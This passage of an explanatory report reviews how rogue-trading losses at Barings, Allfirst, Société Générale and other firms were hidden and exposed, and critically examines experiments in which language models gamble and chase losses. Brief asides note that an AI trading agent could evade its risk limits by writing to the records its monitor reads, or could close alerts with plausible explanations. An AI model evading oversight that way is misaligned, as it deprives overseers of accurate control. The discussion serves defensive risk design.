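- From 1992, Barings' London securities business received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. These included account 88888, but nobody in London analysed them.

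- By the end of April 1994, the unexplained dollar requests had gone on for so long that, in the High Court's view, Barings should have investigated. London kept paying.

- In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson held too much power and could override the controls. They recommended that he give up four duties, including supervising the settlement staff and signing cheques. Simon Jones, the operations chief in Singapore, told them this would happen immediately, but Leeson kept all four.

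- From November 1994, the funding requests were usually round sums, split equally between clients and Barings' own trading. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, and the treasury department's manager, David Hughes, both found this suspicious, since the two sets of positions would hardly ever need the same amount. Hawes put it down to poor bookkeeping. A clerk in Singapore had in fact been making up the breakdown to match the total.

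- On 5 January 1995, SIMEX asked about a margin shortfall of about $100 million in account 88888. As Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster*, reports, Barings' staff couldn't explain it while Leeson was away.

- On 11 January, SIMEX wrote to Jones about the shortfall and said that Barings appeared to be financing a customer's margin, which its rules prohibited. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy of the letter to the heads of operations in London.

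- Later in January, the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found that an American firm apparently owed the Singapore office about $80 million. The supporting documents were forged. The finance director, the head of the Singapore operations and the investment bank's chief executive all heard about the problem. Committees met on 8 and 13 February and accepted that it was an "operational error". Vines and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings staff face fresh inquiry*, report that the Singapore inspectors later accused some executives of deliberately covering this warning up.

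- On 27 January, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked Barings about rumours that it couldn't meet its margin calls in Osaka. Managers believed that the positions were hedged, so they dismissed the concern.

SIMEX could intervene as well as ask questions. The Independent reported that the exchange knew about the large Nikkei positions but decided not to act after Barings assured it in January and February that the bank could pay. The Osaka exchange published the positions of its most active traders, but Kuprianov says SIMEX apparently never used that list to check whether Leeson's trades in Osaka offset his trades in Singapore.

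### What ended the trading

The losses came to light when Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, tried to match the cash with the positions, just as the money was running out. He travelled to Singapore with Hawes in early February and couldn't reconcile the accounts. One discrepancy alone was $190 million. He tried for more than a week to meet Leeson, who was hard to find, while London kept sending money.

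On Thursday 23 February, Barings failed to meet its margin requirements on SIMEX. The same day, Railton found Leeson on the trading floor and persuaded him to come to a meeting that evening. After a few difficult questions, Leeson said he would be back shortly, left the room, and then left Singapore with his wife. Railton and others searched Leeson's records and quickly found evidence of enormous losses.

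Barings' chairman told the Bank of England about the losses on 24 February. No buyer came forward over the weekend, and on 26 February the bank went into administration, a form of insolvency. The exchanges took control of its open positions, and the Nikkei dropped sharply when other traders learned that so many of its contracts were about to be sold.

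## Later rogue-trading and treasury losses, and what exposed them

### Allfirst: invented options and a losing bet on the yen

In February 2002, seven years after Barings failed, the Baltimore bank Allfirst discovered that its currency trader John Rusnak had lost $691 million. Its parent, Allied Irish Banks (AIB), commissioned an inquiry. The resulting *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, 2002) traces the fraud to about 1997, when Rusnak bought large amounts of yen for future delivery and the yen fell.

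He hid the losses with pairs of fake options. For each pair, he recorded selling a yen option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore for a large fee and buying a matching option from the same bank for the same fee, so no cash had to move. The option he claimed to have sold expired that same day, while the one he claimed to have bought lasted about a month. By the next morning, Allfirst's books showed only the second option, which looked like a valuable asset and offset his losses. When it expired, he replaced it with another.

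The trades made no sense, because options with different expiry dates should have different prices and a valuable option should not expire unused. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired within a day. Rusnak also seems to have persuaded an employee in the back office, which confirms and settles trades, that pairs with no net payment needed no confirmation. Confirming them would have meant calling Asia in the middle of the night.

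The hidden loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001. These totals don't prove that Rusnak raised his bets because he was losing, since the inquiry published no matching record of his positions. His trades in 2001 are better evidence. His supervisor told him to use less of the bank's money, so he sold five real options for a total of $300 million. They worked like loans, because he received cash immediately and Allfirst would owe money a year later. Some also increased his bet on the yen. He had already lost more than $300 million, and he was borrowing to keep trading and adding to a losing position. He then invented more trades to make it look as if Allfirst had bought the options back.

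Allfirst set limits of $200,000 on Rusnak's monthly loss and $1.55 million on his value at risk, an estimate of the loss that his portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. The limits failed because Rusnak supplied the numbers used to check them. His invented options seemed to offset his real positions, and he reported nonexistent late trades on 52 of the 58 days that AIB's staff later sampled. The employee who checked his value at risk took those trades from a spreadsheet linked to Rusnak's computer. Even the exchange rates came through that computer, because Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. A trading agent that could write to the records its risk monitor reads could get around its limits in the same way.

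The warnings began in April 1999, when the back office told Allfirst's treasurer that it could not get confirmations for trades in Rusnak's accounts at other banks. The treasurer suspended his use of those accounts for a short time, and his supervisors promised to review every trade. The investigators found no evidence that they did. Other people came close to finding the fraud:

- In March 2000, Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a payment of more than $1 billion. AIB learned that Citibank owed Allfirst even more in return, and nobody asked why the positions were so large.
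- In August 2000, auditors checked 25 transactions. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were fake, so a sample of five would have included a fake more than 95% of the time.
- In May 2001, someone in the market told AIB that Allfirst was trading very heavily. The treasurer replied that turnover averaged $159 million a day. He then began to receive daily reports, which showed almost $4 billion on some days.

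In January 2002, the treasurer finally became alarmed by the turnover and ordered Rusnak's positions closed. A back-office supervisor checked whether Rusnak was still trading and noticed two trade tickets without confirmations. His staff found 12 such trades and phoned the Asian banks, which had no record of the options or didn't trade them. Rusnak produced 12 written confirmations, which he had made on his own computer and kept in a file named "fake docs". The staff still insisted on confirming by phone, and on Monday 4 February Rusnak didn't come to work.

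### Société Générale: a rogue trader in profit

Not every rogue trader is chasing a loss. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, had a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion at the end of 2007. In January 2008 he lost that profit and another €4.9 billion.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), an investigation by the bank's internal inspectors, dates Kerviel's first large hidden position to July 2005. He was supposed to trade products linked to shares and indices and hedge the risk, but he bet on the market's direction instead. He recorded 947 fake trades that seemed to offset these bets, and cancelled them before anyone tried to confirm or settle them.

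| Date | Kerviel's hidden position in index futures |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2007 | €0.85 billion, betting on a fall |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion, betting on a fall |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, betting on a fall |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion, betting on a fall |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall, after he had closed and rebuilt the position |
| 31 December 2007 | None |
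| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise |

It is unclear whether the position grew because of losses. It grew in each of the first three months of 2007, while futures on Germany's DAX share index in his main account lost €15 million in January, made €42 million in February and lost €30 million in March. The DAX rose by about 15% from April to mid-July, so he was probably adding to a losing position then. His bets paid off when shares fell later in the year.

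He started January 2008 with a large profit and no index position, so his first purchases can't have been an attempt to recover that year's losses. European shares then fell while he kept buying, and the later purchases may well have been loss-chasing. The bank lost €6.4 billion when it closed the position.

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but his hidden trades raised the official profits on which his bonus depended. He reported €25 million from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that to legitimate trades. He also moved €39 million of hidden profit into his official results, which more than covered a €36 million loss on shares.

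Kerviel's manager found an unhedged overnight position of about €10 million in July 2005 and told him off informally. From June 2006, the control departments raised 74 alerts about his trades. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. The bank had earlier counted 93 alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*.

The alerts included a trade due to mature on a Saturday, which staff noticed in May 2007. In July, they found a €7 billion trade with a made-up counterparty. In November, the futures exchange Eurex asked about his strategy and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours.

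The staff who handled these alerts had mostly followed their procedures, which required them to clear discrepancies but not to check whether the trader's explanation was true. When Kerviel cancelled or corrected the trade, the discrepancy disappeared. He varied his methods so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same people, and he used forged emails seven times. His manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In March, Kerviel approved the results of his own main account.

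At Barings, Leeson's requests for cash were among the clearest warnings. Société Générale, however, paid one daily total for all its traders, which hid Kerviel's share. In the first 18 days of January 2008, staff had to make five cash payments of more than €500 million towards security deposits, compared with one such payment in all of 2007. This increase was a sign of trouble, but no rule required anyone to ask the reason for it.

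The bank caught Kerviel through the fake trades he had invented to hide his profit. On 31 December 2007, his books contained eight false contracts that named a subsidiary of the bank as the counterparty and showed a loss of about €1.5 billion. In early January he had the counterparty changed to an outside broker. The bank's systems then showed a huge credit risk on that broker and raised an alert on 7 January.

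Kerviel cancelled the contracts two days later. The employee who had asked for an explanation later admitted that she had not understood it, but her department considered the matter closed once the alert disappeared. But the accounts department calculated the bank's required capital from data sent on 8 January, before the cancellation, so the contracts turned up again on 15 January. Accountants kept asking questions, so Kerviel named a different counterparty and forged an email from it. On Saturday 19 January, the bank contacted that counterparty and learned that the trades were fictitious. It discovered the €49 billion position the next day.

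Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. The bank's own inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither the size of his positions nor how he hid them. The bank had an interest in that conclusion, and the inspectors couldn't interview his former manager or question the assistant who had entered almost 15% of the false trades. But they did criticise the managers for tolerating smaller unauthorised bets and for ignoring profits that had grown sixfold in a year.

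### UBS and National Australia Bank: breached limits and accepted explanations

Prompted by Kerviel's case, the Swiss bank UBS reviewed its defences in July 2008 and found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit systematically for long. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator fined the bank £29.7 million, reports that unauthorised trading and concealment began in December 2008. By September 2011, Kweku Adoboli had lost $2.3 billion on UBS's exchange-traded funds desk in London. The 2008 review had suggested a closer look at that part of the business, but UBS later decided against it because auditors had recently covered the desk.

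Adoboli lost most of the money on share-index futures. He recorded real trades late and invented others that seemed to offset his positions. Some of the invented trades were with an unnamed "internal" counterparty, for which the system didn't require a matching entry from anyone else in the bank. Others had delayed settlement dates, so no one would expect payment until later.

The desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011, and its managers didn't ask how. Between 23 June and 15 July 2011, the desk exceeded its risk limits four times. After one breach, the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit but reminded it to get permission first. After two others, nobody took any specific action.

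In August, Adoboli asked the accountants to leave a total of $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the daily figures, claiming booking errors and delays. A junior accountant agreed without properly challenging him. The month-end check for July had found a gap of 209 million Swiss francs. A risk committee discussed the gap and decided no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared it on 31 August. Two weeks later, after further questions from an accountant, he confessed in an email.

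The FSA found that the unauthorised trading was much smaller before June 2011 than in the final months. It published no daily positions or losses, so its account doesn't show whether Adoboli's bets grew in response to losses.

Limits failed in much the same way at National Australia Bank, where four currency-options traders had lost A$360 million by January 2004. According to *Report damns NAB’s internal controls while regulator demands changes*, they routinely breached their risk limits. *NAB releases Apra report* describes how Australia's banking regulator blamed line managers for failing to act on warnings from the bank's own risk system and criticised a culture that discouraged people from taking problems to the board.

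The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* summarises a separate inquiry by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The desk's exposure to the US dollar rose sharply in late 2003, and it lost heavily when the dollar fell. The traders hid the losses with false trades for up to three months, until junior staff alerted management. On this account, the exposure grew before these losses, so the increase alone doesn't show that the traders were chasing earlier ones.

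National Australia Bank (NAB) initially reported a loss of A$180 million and, according to Rajwade's *Internal control of derivatives* (2004), was highly confident that it would not grow. The actual loss was twice as large. The regulator, APRA, had raised concerns about risk management with the board in January 2003, a year before the losses came to light (Financial Standard, *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003*, 2004). *NAB publishes report on options losses* reports that the bank dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor.

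### JPMorgan: a losing position that managers could see

A losing position can also grow while managers know about it. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded the derivatives in London, the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. His managers knew about the positions and had approved the strategy.

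A US Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio's net size tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The portfolio was losing money as it grew, about $100 million in January, somewhat less in February and more than $500 million in March. The traders were partly trying to balance old positions with new ones, which they thought would reduce the risk.

In January, the portfolio pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk, and JPMorgan temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, it adopted a new model that roughly halved the investment office's estimated value at risk. This ended the breach, although the positions had not shrunk. By the end of April, the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times, according to the subcommittee.

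Another of the bank's measures did give an accurate warning. *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks in Big Trades*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of press coverage, reports that in February the measure projected a loss of $6.3 billion and that a senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage".

The traders also began to conceal some of the losses by valuing their positions at unusually favourable prices, and the subcommittee concluded that the bank had misled regulators and investors. But the trades were so large that outsiders could see their effect on market prices. Journalists reported on the positions in April, and in May the bank announced a loss of $2 billion, which continued to grow.

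### Orange County and China Aviation Oil: treasuries that ran short of cash

Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County in California, managed about $7.5 billion for the county and other local bodies. He borrowed against the securities he bought to build a portfolio of about $20 billion that would do well if interest rates stayed low. The US Federal Reserve raised rates repeatedly in 1994, and the fund lost about $1.6 billion.

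With leverage of about 2.7, an 8% fall in the portfolio's value wiped out more than a fifth of the fund's own money and raised leverage to about 3.1 without any new trades. Citron responded largely by refusing to close a losing position, treating the losses as paper losses that would disappear if he held the securities until they matured. But the county also added to the bet by borrowing $600 million in the summer of 1994 to invest in the fund.

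Citron's strategy was public. John Moorlach, who ran against him for treasurer that spring, warned that the fund was heading for large losses, but Citron won the election. He did conceal some things, and later pleaded guilty to misleading investors and misallocating interest. In November, outside advisers calculated the size of the loss. Lenders then refused to renew their loans and began to sell the securities they held as collateral. The county filed for bankruptcy on 6 December 1994.

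China Aviation Oil, a Singapore company that bought jet fuel for China, is a clear example of losses leading to bigger bets. It began speculating in oil options in March 2003 and later sold call options, which give the buyer the right to buy oil at a fixed price. The seller receives a fee but loses money if the price rises far enough. Oil prices rose sharply in 2004.

PwC also investigated this case. According to *CAO used “incorrect mark-to-market methodology”*, the company closed options that were about to expire and replaced them with longer-dated ones in January, June and September 2004. Each replacement gave the price more time to fall, and the fees for the new options could help pay for closing the old ones. But the company remained exposed to further price rises.

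*A wrong-way bet* draws on an affidavit by the chief executive, Chen Jiulin. By mid-2004, the losses had reached $30 million, and accepting them would have hurt the company. It instead moved the positions into 2005 and 2006 and made them larger. By late October, it had positions on 52 million barrels, so a further rise of $1 a barrel could cost it up to $52 million, more than the whole loss at mid-year.

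The company helped hide the problem by valuing options in its accounts at what they would be worth if exercised immediately, ignoring the chance that the price would move further before they expired. This misstated the 2003 profit by only S$0.6 million, but the method became far more misleading as the company sold more and longer-dated options.

Margin calls increased after the June replacement, and by October the company had run out of money. PwC put the company's paper losses at $367 million on 8 October. The parent company sold some of its shares in the company on 21 October, when, Euromoney reports, the parent already knew about the losses. The parent also lent the company more than $100 million, which gave it a little more time.

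Several trading partners then closed their contracts because the company couldn't pay its margin calls. On 29 November, it obtained a court order to call a creditors' meeting, and it disclosed the losses the next day. GlobalCapital's *State Co. Commodity Losses Could Put Breaks On China Liberalization* gives the first estimate as $390 million, with about $160 million still to come. China Aviation Oil's *Explanatory Statement to Scheme of Arrangement* (2006) gives the final loss on options for 2004 as S$894.5 million.

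### What exposed the losses

| Case | First warning on record | Time until exposure | What exposed the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County | An election opponent's public warnings, spring 1994 | About 6 months | Outside advisers' calculation, followed by lenders' refusal to renew loans |
| Allfirst | Back office can't confirm trades, April 1999 | 34 months | Missing confirmations, then calls to the supposed counterparties |
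| National Australia Bank | Regulator's concerns about risk management, January 2003 | 12 months | Junior colleagues |
| China Aviation Oil | First replacement of options as oil rose, January 2004 | 10 months | Margin calls the company couldn't pay |
| Société Générale | Manager finds an unhedged position, July 2005 | 30 months | A capital calculation, then contact with the supposed counterparty |
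| UBS | Desk exceeds its risk limits, June 2011 | 12 weeks | An accountant's questions, then a confession |
| JPMorgan | Portfolio pushes the bank over a risk limit, January 2012 | 3 months | Press reports about the effect on market prices |

The times are only roughly comparable. The UBS time looks short because the FSA focused on the last three and a half months, but the hidden trading lasted 33 months. The regulator's early warning to National Australia Bank concerned its risk management in general, not the four traders.

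At Allfirst and Société Générale, employees repeatedly found suspicious trades and asked the trader to explain them. The frauds ended soon after someone asked the supposed counterparty instead. An AI agent can produce a plausible explanation in seconds, so a control that closes alerts on the agent's explanation alone would be just as weak.

The need for cash ended the trading at the two treasuries, because the cash had to come from outsiders. But a cash call comes late, after losses have grown. China Aviation Oil's losses grew from $30 million in mid-2004 to $367 million by the day in October when PwC measured them.

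### What these cases can't show

All these cases became known because they ended badly. A trader who hid a loss, doubled down and won the money back would usually leave nothing to investigate. If 1,000 hidden traders had the same odds as the doublers in Brown and colleagues' simulation, about four would fail in a year and the rest might never be noticed. The real odds are unknown, but the survivors could easily outnumber the famous failures.

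Some of the failures looked like successes for a while. Rusnak recovered part of his losses in late 1999 and reduced his invented options. Kerviel had closed all his index positions by the end of 2007, and if he had stopped there, his bank would have had an unexplained profit. Interest rates fell in 1995, so Citron's fund would have recovered much of its loss if its lenders had waited.

Société Générale searched its equity, bond, currency and commodity businesses around the world for other uses of Kerviel's techniques and for similar warning signs. It found no other fraud of the same kind. This is evidence that no one else at the bank was using his methods, but a trader who used different ones could have escaped the search.

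The inquiries also don't show how reliable the warnings were. Investigators collected every alert about Kerviel but didn't publish a matching count for honest traders on nearby desks. At UBS, junior staff had come to expect discrepancies from Adoboli's desk, which is partly why they stopped investigating them. If honest traders often set off the same alerts, then Kerviel's 74 alerts in 19 months are weaker evidence than they seem, and a rule that stopped trading after each alert would mostly stop honest traders. Measuring the warnings' reliability would require the records of all the traders, including those who made money.

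## Gambling experiments with language models

An experiment can record every player, including those who stop early or win, whereas the inquiries into rogue traders could study only the people who got caught. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine and recorded all 19,200 games. They use "addiction" to mean a pattern of choices that clinicians look for in problem gamblers, such as chasing losses, and do not claim that a model feels any craving.

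### The slot machine

Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid back three times the stake if it won, so the average result for each dollar staked was

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

The best strategy was to stop immediately. Each round, the prompt listed the model's balance and earlier results, sometimes with a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses". The model then either bet or stopped, and the game ended when it stopped or ran out of money.

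In half of the games, every bet was $10 (fixed stakes). In the other half, the model chose each stake, from $5 to $100 (free stakes). The researchers also used every combination of five optional passages in the prompt: an instruction to set its own target balance, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. This made 32 prompts, or 64 conditions with the two betting rules, and each model played 50 games in each condition.

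### Measuring loss-chasing

All three of Lee and colleagues' measures start from r, the stake divided by the balance just before the bet:

- Betting aggression is the average of r over all rounds, with any value above 1 counted as 1.
- Extreme betting is the proportion of rounds in which r is at least 0.5.
- Loss-chasing is the average relative rise in r after a loss, with falls counted as zero.

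Written out, the loss-chasing index is the average of

max(0, (r in the next round − r in the losing round) ÷ r in the losing round)

over all losses that the model followed with another bet. Here is an invented game:

| Round | Balance | Stake | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | Loss |
| 2 | $90 | $18 | 0.20 | Loss |
| 3 | $72 | $18 | 0.25 | Win |
| 4 | $108 | $54 | 0.50 | Loss |
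| 5 | $54 | $9 | 0.17 | Win, then the player stops |

After the first loss, r doubles, which counts as 1.00. After the second, it rises by a quarter, which counts as 0.25. After the third, it falls, which counts as zero. The index is therefore (1.00 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.42. Betting aggression is 0.24 and extreme betting is 0.20.

The example also shows some weaknesses of the index. The player staked $18 both before and after the second loss, and r rose only because the balance had shrunk, much as leverage can rise by itself. The largest increase came after a win, so the index doesn't count it. Falls count as zero, so the sharp cut in round 5 doesn't offset the earlier rises, and even a player who ignores results can get a positive score. Someone who flips a coin each round to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of the balance would score 0.25 on average. The index is therefore of little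 use without also looking at what the same player does after wins.

### What free stakes did

All six models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes. The bankruptcy rate was between 0% and 3.1% with fixed stakes, and between 5% and 72% with stakes they chose.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Average rounds, free stakes | Average stake, free stakes |
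|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $10.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $44.80 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $23.80 |

This gap arises partly because a player who stakes $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to go bankrupt, and with fixed stakes the models played only two to nine rounds on average.

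The models also reached bankruptcy in different ways. LLaMA and Claude made many moderate bets. LLaMA bet about $570 in total per game and lost about $60, close to the machine's average take of 10% of each dollar bet. Gemini made a few very large bets, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came on the first bet. Loss-chasing can't explain those 320 bankruptcies, because Gemini had not yet lost anything.

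Changes from one round to the next are better evidence of loss-chasing. When the models could choose their stakes, the share of the balance they staked (r) rose by 58% after a loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed stakes, r rose by 10% after a loss, only because the balance had shrunk, and couldn't rise after a win. The gap between free and fixed stakes persisted after runs of up to five losses or five wins.

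The difference between 58% and 10% is not a good measure of deliberate escalation, because 10% is too low a baseline. A player who loses and then stakes the same number of dollars again raises r by a fraction r ÷ (1 − r), which is 11% for someone staking a tenth of the balance and 43% for someone staking three tenths. The models' betting aggression was higher by 0.19 with free stakes, so the shrinking balance would have pushed r up by well over 10% even if the models had never changed their stakes.

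The rise after wins is a further problem. Suppose a player stakes $10 out of $100. If r rises 58% after a loss, the player stakes 15.8% of $90, or about $14. If r rises 28% after a win, the player stakes 12.8% of $120, or about $15. The two bets are nearly the same in dollars, but the proportion of the account staked, which determines how soon the player goes bankrupt, rises about twice as much after a loss. Lee and colleagues note that some models mainly raised their bets after wins, while others kept betting whatever happened.

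The index is also a poor guide to which model will go bankrupt. Gemma scored 0.31 for loss-chasing across fixed and free stakes combined, and LLaMA scored 0.17. But LLaMA went bankrupt 13 times as often with free stakes, mainly because it didn't stop playing.

### Did the models know they were playing a losing game?

The basic prompt gave no odds, so a few bets to find out how the machine worked would have been reasonable. But knowing the odds didn't protect the models much. Lee and colleagues told four of them the payout and the chance of winning, which is enough to work out the 10% expected loss, and let them choose their stakes. The models still went bankrupt in 7.5% to 79% of games.

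Across the four models, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no added passages to 59% with all five. Among prompts with three passages, those that gave the full odds led to bankruptcy in 27.7% of games, compared with 35.9% for the others. Giving the odds may have helped a little, but longer prompts about winning and targets did more harm.

Telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best worked better than giving them the numbers. This statement was tested separately, with a maximum bet of $70. When the models could choose their bet size, adding it to the prompt reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero, and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the statement, although both often did at the same maximum bet when the prompt contained all five passages. The bankruptcy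 rates in these experiments therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### Self-set goals

Lee and colleagues' second experiment replaced the casino with an "investment game". Each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three gambles. The gambles for LLaMA and Gemma were a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% on average, so a model that moves from the first to the last takes more risk for no extra return.

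Models told to set their own target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with about 19% without a target. They also chose the riskiest gamble more often, in 38–42% of decisions compared with 26–32%. This fits the earlier argument that a target encourages an agent to gamble when it is behind. In one game, Claude had $66 left, was trying to get back to at least $100, and wrote, "I need to gain $34 or more."

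The models often raised their targets during play, so having a target may not have made them stop once they reached it. Counting only explicitly stated targets, the models raised them in 25–37% of games with a goal prompt and almost never without one.

The effect varied a lot between models. The bankruptcy rate rose from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 7% to 11% for LLaMA, and it hardly changed for Gemma. Some of the GPT data are also unreliable because many GPT replies hit a length limit before giving a final decision, so the software used the last option and amount mentioned. Claude and Gemini gave complete replies, and their combined bankruptcy rate still rose, from 34–39% to 53–57%.

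Instructing the models to maximise their balance, which is closer to the instruction given in Alpha Arena, did not change the bankruptcy rate in the investment game. It did raise the rate on the slot machine when the models could choose how much to bet.

Letting models choose their stakes had less effect in the investment game than on the slot machine. It mostly made games longer without sharply raising the number of bankruptcies. The maximum bet mattered most. With fixed stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% at $10 to 46.5% at $70. The investment game looks more like trading than the slot machine does, so its weaker effect is a reason for caution about applying the slot-machine result to trading.

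### Is it the size of the bets or the freedom to change them?

On the slot machine, models that could choose their stakes had more choice and could also bet more than $10. To separate these two factors, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum for both groups. One group had to bet exactly the maximum every time, while the other could bet any amount up to it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini at maximums of $10, $30, $50 and $70, with all five passages in the prompt.

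Large bets alone don't explain the bankruptcies. Averaged over the three models, the group that could choose its bets went bankrupt more often at every maximum than the group forced to bet the maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With a $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini never went bankrupt when its stakes were fixed but did so in 40% of games when it could choose them, even though its average chosen stake was only $21.

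However, the comparison is flawed because GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 stake and couldn't go bankrupt in the rest. Gemini provides a fairer test because it played every game under both rules at the $70 maximum. With fixed stakes, it played 2.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With free stakes, it bet less each time but played 5.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

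Gemini also staked more in total when it could choose its bet size, $282 per game against $188 with fixed stakes. Comparing the two groups after the same total amount of betting narrowed the gap in bankruptcy rates but did not close it. By $200 in total stakes, Gemini had gone bankrupt in 34% of games with free stakes and 18% of games with fixed ones.

### The four-step test

A model with free stakes chooses its first stake, can change it later, and has a range of amounts to choose from. Lee and colleagues added these freedoms one at a time for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that had gone bankrupt most often.

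| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Games with at least one bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

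LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could revise its stake every round. Letting it choose its stake only once made little difference, and neither did raising the maximum stake to $100.

Players who can revise their stake can do so after wins as well as losses, so the jump alone doesn't show that losses were responsible. LLaMA's behavior after the first loss is a better clue. It quit more than half the time when it had to keep its original stake, but bet again in every game when it could pick a new one. With a fixed stake, a player must either repeat the bet that just lost or leave. Being able to revise the stake adds the option of continuing with a different bet, which LLaMA always took.

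Games in which LLaMA never bet explain very little of the result in the four-step test. Among games with at least one bet, the bankruptcy rate still rises from about 6% under the second rule to 88% under the third. Games without bets are a bigger problem in a related comparison of fixed and revisable stakes, with 100 games per group. LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 6% with fixed stakes to 82% with revisable stakes, and Gemma's rose from 1% to 15%, but only 56 of LLaMA's fixed-stake games and 21 of Gemma's included a bet. LLaMA's increase is too large for this to explain, but Gemma's fixed-stake rate rests on one bankruptcy in 21 games with a bet, which is too few to conclude much.

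The test gives much stronger evidence that LLaMA kept gambling after losses than that losses made it bet more. Its average stake was lower under the rule that bankrupted it most often, and it usually went broke through a long series of moderate bets. In a separate analysis of the main experiment, r tended to rise during LLaMA's games, more steeply with free stakes than with fixed ones, but a shrinking balance causes some of that rise. An agent that repeats the same losing trade until its money runs out may do as much damage as one that doubles down, but a check only for growing positions would miss it.

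Lee and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for words such as "recover" and "win back". After losses, five of the six models used this language more often when they could choose how much to bet. But such words can appear in warnings against chasing losses as well as in plans to do so. For example, the researchers list as loss recovery a passage in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet" and then explained why that was dangerous.

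### A poor persona keeps playing

A model's response to losing may also depend on who the prompt tells it to be. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 three personas:

| Persona | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 |
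| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve your finances | 37.4 |

At least half of the Poor persona's sessions reached the game's 50-round limit. The persona's average bet was only $6.74, but that was 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the Middle persona.

Dubedy argues that this matches prospect theory because the Poor persona sees itself as already losing and so takes risks. But the persona hadn't lost anything when the game began. It was also told to take risks, while the Rich persona was told to avoid them. Because the balance and the instruction changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 roughly followed its instructions.

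Bet sizes are more informative and don't show loss-chasing. The Middle persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. The Poor persona's bets stayed much the same whatever had just happened.

One objection to the experiment by Lee and colleagues is that all play on their slot machine loses money on average. Dubedy's three machines help address this. A winning bet always paid double, but the odds differed. One machine paid out half the time, so players broke even on average. Another paid out 35% of the time, an average loss of 30 cents per dollar. The third began with a 40% chance of winning, which rose by 5 percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. After three losses in a row the chance was 55%, so continuing or even betting more could be sensible. GPT-4.1 barely distinguished this machine from the 35% one, giving them average fairness scores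 of 55 and 54 out of 100. The Poor persona played longest on all three machines, so its persistence didn't come from working out the odds.

### Do newer models behave differently?

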